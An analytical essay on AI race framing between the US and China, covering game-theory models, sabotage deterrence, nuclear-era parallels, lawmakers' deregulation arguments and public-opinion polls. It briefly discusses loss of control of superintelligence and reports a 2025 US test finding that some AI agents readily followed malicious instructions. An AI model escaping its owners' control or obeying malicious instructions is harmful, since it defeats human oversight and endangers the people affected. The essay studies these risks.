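Beliefs about a rival can change a government's choice only if the best choice depends on what the rival does. Many supporters of racing think the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country does better by racing whether or not its rival does. If they are right, race talk does little harm, because both countries would race without it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma of this kind. A country gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. The exact numbers don't matter, only their order. They then argue that three of the numbers are wrong:

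- If both countries race, each should get 1 point instead of 2, because of the higher risks of war and loss of control.
- A country that races alone should get 3 instead of 4, because even the first country to build AGI may not be able to dominate the others.
- If neither races, each should get 5 instead of 3, because they could cooperate on safety.

Each country now does best by matching its rival, whether the rival races or holds back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Two countries that both want to avoid a race can still end up in one because neither trusts the other, so talk that destroys trust can make a race more likely.

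*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. But even in a trust dilemma, a country that cannot check what its rival is doing may race as a precaution. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless.

### Would a lead buy time for safety?

Some people who want the United States to race take the danger of superintelligence seriously. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the country needs a lead so that it has time to be careful. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country two years ahead could spend one of them making its AI controllable and still finish first. It could then negotiate worldwide safety rules from a position of strength. A country only one month ahead could hardly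 delay at all without losing its lead.

Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of this. When both teams know each other's capabilities and hostility is 0.5, a team that leads by 0.1 sets its safety at 20 per cent, and a team that leads by 0.4 sets it at 80 per cent.

Supporters also make the technical argument that slowing AI down would slow safety research if that research depends on very capable AI systems. Safety researchers may need such systems to study, and may be able to use them as research assistants. OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher to help with safety research.

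Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests that detect a dangerous model also help little if the developer won't stop. And some dangers have to be addressed through laws or treaties, which better AI can't speed up much.

A lead may also be hard to keep. AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five could stop the most capable state attackers, so China might steal a leading model. China might also respond to American talk of dominance by speeding up its own development, which would shrink the American lead.

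The country that is ahead also has to be willing to slow down. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. A president who had told voters for years that coming second would be a disaster would also find it hard to announce a voluntary delay.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the main assumptions of those who want to race and argue that these make a race self-defeating. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a race has three dangers:

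- **War.** If Chinese leaders believed that American superintelligence would leave them defenceless, they would have a strong reason to attack American data centres before the Americans finished it.
- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also defeat its owner's. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely quickly, which is also when people would be most likely to lose control of it.
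- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of such a system would gain enormous power at home. An American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

They conclude that both countries should prefer an agreement that each could verify. Their case is strong against anyone who holds both assumptions. It is weaker against someone who thinks superintelligence would bring a large but not decisive advantage, since China would then have less reason to attack. But that person also has less reason to accept extra danger to be first.

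### Would officials ignore AI without a rival?

Rivalry may get officials to take powerful AI seriously. A minister who dismisses a computer scientist's warning may listen if told that a hostile army could have the technology first. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and within a year the United States had created NASA and sharply increased federal spending on science education. Fear of Chinese theft could similarly persuade a government to pay for secure data centres and background checks. These measures would also make it harder for terrorists to steal a model, or for a model to copy itself onto outside computers.

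This argument supports using rivalry to improve security much better than it supports using it to improve safety in general. A well-guarded laboratory can still build a system that nobody can control, and strict secrecy keeps out independent inspectors as well as spies. Officials who first hear of AI as a contest also learn to see delay as dangerous. When President Trump and Speaker Johnson discussed the warnings of September 2026, they cited China as a reason not to slow down.

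### What if the race is real?

Denying a real race could be dangerous too. In the numerical example, American leaders who are careful because they wrongly trust China end up with 0.40 instead of 0.61.

Believing they are in a race can make scientists less careful even after their rival has stopped competing, as happened with biological weapons. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it hid the work in closed cities that most maps left out, and Soviet biologists put performance ahead of safety partly because they feared that the Americans would catch up.

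American talk of a race would have done little to help, since some of those scientists already suspected the Americans of cheating. Inspections might have helped by reassuring the Soviet side and exposing its violations. Similarly, a government that suspects a secret Chinese AI project can gather intelligence, protect its laboratories and ask for inspections without announcing that it has to win a race. But critics of race framing would lose credibility if they dismissed every report of Chinese progress as propaganda.

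### Could the threat of sabotage prevent a race?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed another approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They think rivals can deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. A country could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. If each side expects this, neither has much to gain from rushing ahead. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

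The proposal to deter superintelligence projects by threatening to attack them is not an argument for a race. Rendall and colleagues quote its warning that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed worse. But deterrence works only if both the American and Chinese governments believe that superintelligence would be decisive or extremely dangerous. If Chinese leaders thought such claims were American hype, they wouldn't fear an American project enough to attack it, or expect an attack on their own. Deterrence therefore depends on a belief that critics of race framing want to weaken.

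Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could delay dangerous development but are unsure whether it is worth the risk. Better algorithms and chips would gradually let developers build dangerous systems without the huge data centres that are easy targets. If cyber defences improved, missiles might be the only way left to threaten a data centre. A country might also attack by mistake, because it is hard to tell from outside what a data centre is doing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would start a war over activity that looks harmless, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

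Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays, considers whether the greatest danger lies in the race itself or in the uncertain period before AGI. Deterrence could make that period more dangerous, because each government would have to guess how close the other was to AGI and decide whether to strike.

### The missile gap and the atomic bomb

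The missile gap is the clearest case of a mistaken belief that led to a real race. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that he hoped the United States would give up and accept Soviet demands. Instead, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

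The United States went on to build about 1,000 long-range missiles. The Soviet Union, now far behind, put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962 and had more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1970. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, blamed an "action-reaction phenomenon" for the build-up. He also said that the United States would have built fewer missiles if it had known more about Soviet plans. This strongly supports the argument that talk of a race is self-fulfilling, because the build-up was a response to a Soviet lead that did not exist.

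The missile gap also shows that information can reduce danger. With accurate figures in 1958, the Americans would have known that they had no gap to close. Campaigners who rely on the model of Armstrong and colleagues therefore shouldn't conclude that secrecy is generally safer. The case is less useful as evidence about carelessness, because a country can build more missiles without making each one less safe.

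The atomic bomb project is a closer parallel to AI, because its scientists were developing a technology that nobody had built before. They began largely because they feared a German bomb. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would take too long and gave up control of the research. The Americans didn't know this and greatly expanded their own work that year. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP by 1944. They also describe the physicist Edward Teller's fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this was very unlikely, but some scientists remained worried until after the first test.

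In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project the next month, but almost all his colleagues stayed. They tested the bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act in 1939, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

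Fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, but the project continued after that fear ended. The United States was still at war with Japan and had already spent a fortune on the bomb, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. AI companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres would also have reasons to continue if politicians stopped talking about China.

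Talk of a race can't explain how the atomic bomb project began, because the work was secret. The secrecy even led the Soviet Union to compete, since the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were building a bomb when their physicists stopped publishing. A government that stopped talking about an AI race but hid its research might alarm its rival more than one that boasted and kept publishing.

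### What happens in role-play

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies over several years of rapid progress. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's organisers learned from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

Companies usually began to race each other. They often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Players then tended to split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winners from deploying their most advanced AI. Cooperation was hard and usually required governments to step in. Players often deceived each other even after agreeing to slow down. The organisers came to think that a good outcome often depended on an agreement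 that let both democratic and non-democratic governments keep their independence.

The games show how quickly players who expect a race can end up in conflict. They give little evidence that talk causes races, because the organisers designed the game to resemble one. The same people designed the game, ran it and drew the lessons, as they acknowledge. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied partly on memory. Most groups included people who worked on AI or were training to, and five games took place at conferences for people already worried about its dangers.

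The organisers could test the effect of race talk by giving groups different briefings. Half the groups, chosen at random, would read that the United States and China were racing, and the other half would read the same facts without the word "race" or any mention of winning. Observers who didn't know which briefing a group had read could count how often players skipped safety work or hid their research.

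### Other ways to describe the situation

#### A shared danger

Governments that see AI as a shared danger, as many campaigners would prefer, may still have reason to rush. In the numerical example, suppose American leaders come to believe that superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster however carefully anyone builds it. Against a rushing China, care is now worth 0.22 and rushing 0.38. Both values are lower than before, but rushing is still better because the leaders face the same danger whoever wins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same in a more general model, where a catastrophe that would hit both sides equally does not affect either side's choice.

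The warning is more useful if leaders can also choose an agreement under which neither country builds superintelligence. Suppose they value that outcome at 0.5. When the risk from a rushed winner was 20 per cent, they preferred a race in which both sides rushed, which was worth 0.61. At the higher risk, that race is worth only 0.38, so they prefer the agreement. Campaigners who talk about a shared danger should therefore also explain how the two countries could agree to stop and how each could check that the other had stopped.

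Governments may also disagree about what the shared danger is. The Inquirer opinion article *AI's greatest risk* argues that warnings have failed to bring countries together because defining the risk has become another contest between them. A vivid warning can even encourage a race. The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) objected that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to own it. Campaigners can reduce this problem by stressing that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, since a weapon its owner can't control is much less tempting.

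#### A race no one wins

Calling AI development "a race no one wins" is a better answer to the dominance argument than a general warning about danger, because it directly denies that there is a prize. But it still describes a race, and someone who doubts that AI could escape control may remember only the rival. The phrase is also untrue of the economic contest, where companies and countries can gain from being ahead. A speaker could avoid that objection by saying "nobody wins a race to build something that nobody can control".

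#### The Space Race

Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a collection of essays from the University of Cambridge. One contributor, Verity Harding, suggests comparing AI with the Space Race instead of an arms race. The comparison is useful because the rivals in the Space Race competed fiercely and still agreed on limits. On 27 January 1967, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit.

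That same evening, three American astronauts died when fire broke out in their Apollo capsule during a ground test. In April a Soviet cosmonaut, Vladimir Komarov, died in a new spacecraft with serious known faults. The Space Race therefore shows that rivals can sign a treaty, but not that they will be careful with their own projects.

#### Competition with a common interest

Officials could also say exactly what the two countries are competing for. "We want to sell more AI than China" describes a contest with no finish line, in which a company that delays a product by three months loses some sales but can recover. That goal also gives a rival much less reason for alarm than a promise of dominance. Campaigners who want to stop superintelligence may find this wording too mild, but they can add that neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI.

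Rendall and colleagues make a similar point and suggest that countries share methods for keeping AI under control even while they compete. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The two countries were still enemies, but Americans were safer if nobody could fire Soviet missiles without permission. With AI, safety may be harder to separate from military advantage, because a method that makes a system obey its owner can also make it a better weapon.

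## How do lawmakers and citizens respond to the race argument?

American lawmakers often cite competition with China as a reason not to regulate AI, though some cite it as a reason to test AI systems or guard them better. Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but when pollsters make them choose, most prefer stricter rules to keeping the lead.

### The argument against regulation

In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Sam Altman, a witness, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". At a House hearing the same year, Representative Gary Palmer said the country was in "an arms race with China".

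Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, collects these statements in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and calls the reasoning behind them the "Regulation Sacrifice". Under this reasoning, each month gained in the race does more for national security than safety rules could, so a country should win the race before regulating AI.

AI companies made similar arguments when the Trump administration asked for advice on its 2025 action plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models.

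The House of Representatives went further on 22 May 2025 and passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose to China. But in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, after Republicans as well as Democrats objected that it would stop states from protecting children and artists. The race argument evidently does not always win. In December 2025 President Trump instead signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and also described a race with adversaries.

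Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump also cited China when he resisted a slowdown in September 2026. That month's warnings alarmed Senator Cruz, but someone who finds AI frightening can still think American companies should build it first.

Some people who use the race argument would probably oppose regulation anyway. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, so technology companies were using China as a defence before anyone in Congress worried about superintelligence. Others still accept the premise but have changed their conclusion. Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI would hand power to adversaries. In 2026 he still warned about China but called for a slowdown.

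### Is a lead worth the missing rules?

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the United States and China are competing, and asks whether deregulation would make the winner safer. He thinks it would only if a lead lasted, rules slowed companies significantly, and being first brought more security than hasty development took away.

He doubts that a lead would last. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though American AI companies attracted almost 12 times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2024.

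Supporters of faster AI development could reply that a small lead makes every month more valuable. But unless a brief lead could be decisive, as the dominance doctrine holds, a country that used its lead to run safety tests would be giving up an advantage it was about to lose anyway.

Abiri cites research finding that environmental regulation has generally had small effects on competitiveness. The comparison with AI is loose, because a factory can keep selling its products while it installs a filter, whereas a test before release delays the product. But many AI rules, such as a duty to report accidents, would hardly delay anything. Lawmakers who cite China as a reason to oppose "regulation" in general avoid having to say which rules would make their country lose its lead.

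Abiri also argues that hasty development helps a country's enemies. A model released without safeguards can help foreign hackers or terrorists as well as American businesses, and rivals can steal or copy it. This is a useful reply to a lawmaker who cares mainly about national security, because it appeals only to that concern.

### A similar argument in Beijing

Chinese officials also describe AI as a contest. In February 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in competition between major powers. Abiri argues that this view has led Beijing to loosen some of its rules.

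His main example is China's 2023 regulation of chatbots and similar services. The draft would have required every such service to get advance approval and produce only accurate output. The final version, published that July, dropped both requirements, and Reuters judged it far less onerous. Companies still had to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Beijing relaxed the rules that would have slowed companies most and kept those that protect the party's control.

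Abiri acknowledges that the evidence on China is more circumstantial than the American evidence, because Chinese officials deliberate in private. They may have softened the draft to help a weak economy, or because no company could guarantee that a chatbot would always be accurate. China has added rules since 2023, including a requirement from September 2025 to label AI-generated content. Fear of losing a race may have influenced the 2023 changes, but it hasn't produced steady deregulation.

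Abiri also blames the rivalry for weak international agreements. American officials have rejected strict worldwide limits, arguing that authoritarian countries would ignore them, while Beijing opposes any framework that might hold back its own development. He notes that the Bletchley declaration committed its signatories to little more than meeting again. Rivalry is a plausible cause, but so is the need to get dozens of governments to agree.

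### Rivalry as an argument for rules

Some American politicians have treated competition with other countries as a reason for AI legislation or safety testing. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, presented a plan for AI legislation and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could otherwise "set the rules of the game". President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 warned about losing ground to competitors and told the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two advanced models before their release.

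Companies have combined the two arguments. In its advice on the 2025 action plan, Anthropic asked the government both to develop the ability to "rapidly assess any powerful AI system" for national security risks and to remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment.

The Trump administration has also tested Chinese models. In September 2025 a Commerce Department centre reported that AI agents based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were much more likely to follow malicious instructions than those based on American models. Rivalry with China gives officials more reason to publish results like this than equally embarrassing ones about American models.

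The strongest rules that American officials have justified by rivalry are export controls on chips, which restrict what American companies may sell. Yet officials have applied even these controls unevenly, as Rendall and colleagues note about the H200 chips.

Most of these measures hold back the rival, or help the government learn what a model can do, without making American laboratories wait, so lawmakers who fear losing a race can easily support them. They will probably find it much harder to support a rule that lets an inspector delay an American model, unless they believe China faces a similar delay.

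### What Americans choose

Americans don't seem to share their politicians' focus on China. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten gave high importance to human control of AI and to protecting workers, about half to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

However, when Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults in June how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, only 22 per cent said it was not too important or not at all important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that men and older people rated U.S. leadership higher than women and younger people did, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). RAND concludes that the public's view broadly matches the White House's description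 of a race for dominance.

These results are compatible with support for regulation, because a person can want both safety and a lead. Pollsters have to make people choose between the two to learn which they want more. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if they might mean ceding the lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats and independents were.

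Other polls had similar results. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey in which more Americans supported limits on AI than thought it important to lead China in technology. A coalition of artists' groups that campaigns for such limits paid for the survey. In an older poll reported by TIME, a large majority of voters doubted that the country should race ahead without rules to compete with China. Voters from both parties supported some limits.

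The forced choices are still easier than the one a government would face. "Potentially" ceding the lead is vague, and respondents could reasonably take it to mean that China would sell slightly better chatbots. An opponent of regulation would talk about Chinese drones and cyberattacks instead. A fairer test would state both downsides equally clearly, for example a higher chance of losing control of AI versus a stronger Chinese army.

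Poll questions about a pause can leave out China. The Express Tribune reports that in the September 2026 poll for Politico, 48 per cent favoured a pause, agreeing that AI was already "good enough" and that stopping would reduce the risks. Another 31 per cent wanted to continue, agreeing that advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Neither option, as reported, mentions a rival.

That omission could matter most among Trump voters, who favoured a pause by only 44 per cent to 40, according to Landymore. If a reminder about China moved three in every hundred of them from pausing to continuing, they would favour continuing by 43 per cent to 41. Harris voters favoured a pause by 30 points, so the reminder would have to change far more minds to reverse their answer.

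### Seven countries compared

A treaty would need support in more than one country, and the best recent comparison across countries comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They recruited respondents from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

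The study was a conjoint experiment, which varies the features of options at random to estimate how much each feature affects people's choices. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation. Governments or technology companies would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally.

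Safety mattered most. People chose proposals that aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals that aimed at innovation, or about 56 per cent of the time against 44. In about 43 per cent of pairs, however, both proposals had the same aim, so people could not use it to decide. If those pairs split evenly, the safety proposal's share in the remaining pairs was

(0.56 − 0.43 × 0.5) / 0.57 ≈ 61 per cent

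The preference for international rules was only about a quarter as large overall. By the same calculation, an international proposal beat a national one about 53 per cent of the time. Countries also differed:

| Country | Support for regulating AI (1 to 7) | Preferred rule-maker | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Government | National |
| Britain | 5.54 | Government | International |
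| United States | 5.40 | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Companies, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | No clear preference | International |

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less keen on international rules because their countries have more to lose from them. This is plausible, but British respondents preferred international rules even though Britain also ranks among the top ten AI countries. Chinese respondents may simply trust their own government more than foreign ones, or hesitate to tell a pollster that they don't.

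Preferring national rules is also different from wanting to race. Chinese respondents supported regulation at least as strongly as anyone else. Their preference for safety over innovation was weaker than in most countries, and in the main analysis it narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.072). But they didn't prefer innovation, as one might expect if they put winning the race first.

Only about 61 per cent of respondents passed a demanding test of whether they were reading the questions, but the results hardly changed when Lundgren and Tallberg left out those who failed. A more serious limit for anyone planning a treaty is that the proposals didn't say which countries an international rule would bind. An American who imagined China ignoring the rule might choose differently from one who imagined inspectors in Shanghai. The study also didn't ask about superintelligence, although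 people preferred international rules more strongly for warfare than for the workplace or policing.

The study offers one possible reason why politicians and voters see the race differently. Highly educated respondents with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety over innovation less strongly than others did, and most lawmakers belong to that group. Voters also rarely punish lawmakers for the difference, because few voters rank AI among their most important issues.

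### Experiments on race framing

Only an experiment can show whether hearing the race argument changes anyone's mind, and the closest one is old. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report by a research group then based in Oxford, randomly assigned 2,000 Americans to four groups of about 500. Three of the groups read a short news article:

- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior security official.
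- The article on the risks of an arms race warned that it could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The "common humanity" article gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

The fourth group read no article. Everyone then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

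Only the article quoting Musk made a clear difference. It lowered the average strength of readers' agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. None of the articles made people noticeably more willing to cooperate.

The nationalist article's failure does not show that race talk is harmless. Before answering, all four groups read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Because no group answered without this race frame, the experiment measured only the effect of adding an article to it.

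The two warnings about war also had different results, although they described the same danger. People may have responded more to Musk than to Hawking, or the appeal to common humanity may have weakened the warning.

Many respondents saw no conflict between arming and cooperating, and their answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05). In GovAI's *Appendix C*, the correlation is −0.12 for people who read the Musk article and −0.06 for people who read nothing. GovAI concludes that the Musk readers were more likely to see a conflict, but with about 500 people in each group, chance could easily produce such a small difference. A campaigner who wants people to oppose an arms build-up may therefore have to explain why it would make cooperation harder.

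*conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a much smaller experiment, in which 42 readers of a channel linked to LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk, estimated how likely the United States and China were to cooperate in four ways. About half first imagined being the American president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. The results tentatively suggest that this scenario may have made cooperation seem more likely. But if individual estimates typically varied by 25 points around the average, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 21 would be about 15 points. Readers who expect cooperation also may not want it.

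### Would a promise that China is bound too change minds?

Lawmakers who use the race argument often say that China would ignore any limit. Some conservative men in the Engagious dial tests had the same worry, yet most of them supported a binding agreement. No one appears to have published an experiment that tests how much support for a limit depends on China accepting it too.

Researchers could test how people respond to the race argument by randomly assigning them to six groups. Everyone would read about the same proposal, such as a law that stops companies from training more powerful models until independent inspectors judge them safe. Two groups would also read that the United States and China were racing, two that both countries faced a shared danger, and two only a plain description of the technology. Within each pair, one group would read that China had accepted the same limit and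 admitted inspectors, and the other that China had made no such promise.

The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or roughly 9,400 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference between any two groups. They should repeat the survey in China with the countries reversed, since both governments would have to agree to a treaty. They could also put the same questions to state legislators and congressional staff, but few would take part, so the survey would detect only large differences.

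If the race description lowered support only when China was free to continue, campaigners would do better to explain inspections than to argue about whether a race exists. If it lowered support even when China was bound, people would be responding to the idea of winning, and avoiding the word "race" would matter more. If it made no difference, campaigners could worry less about how voters hear the word and focus more on the lawmakers who use it.
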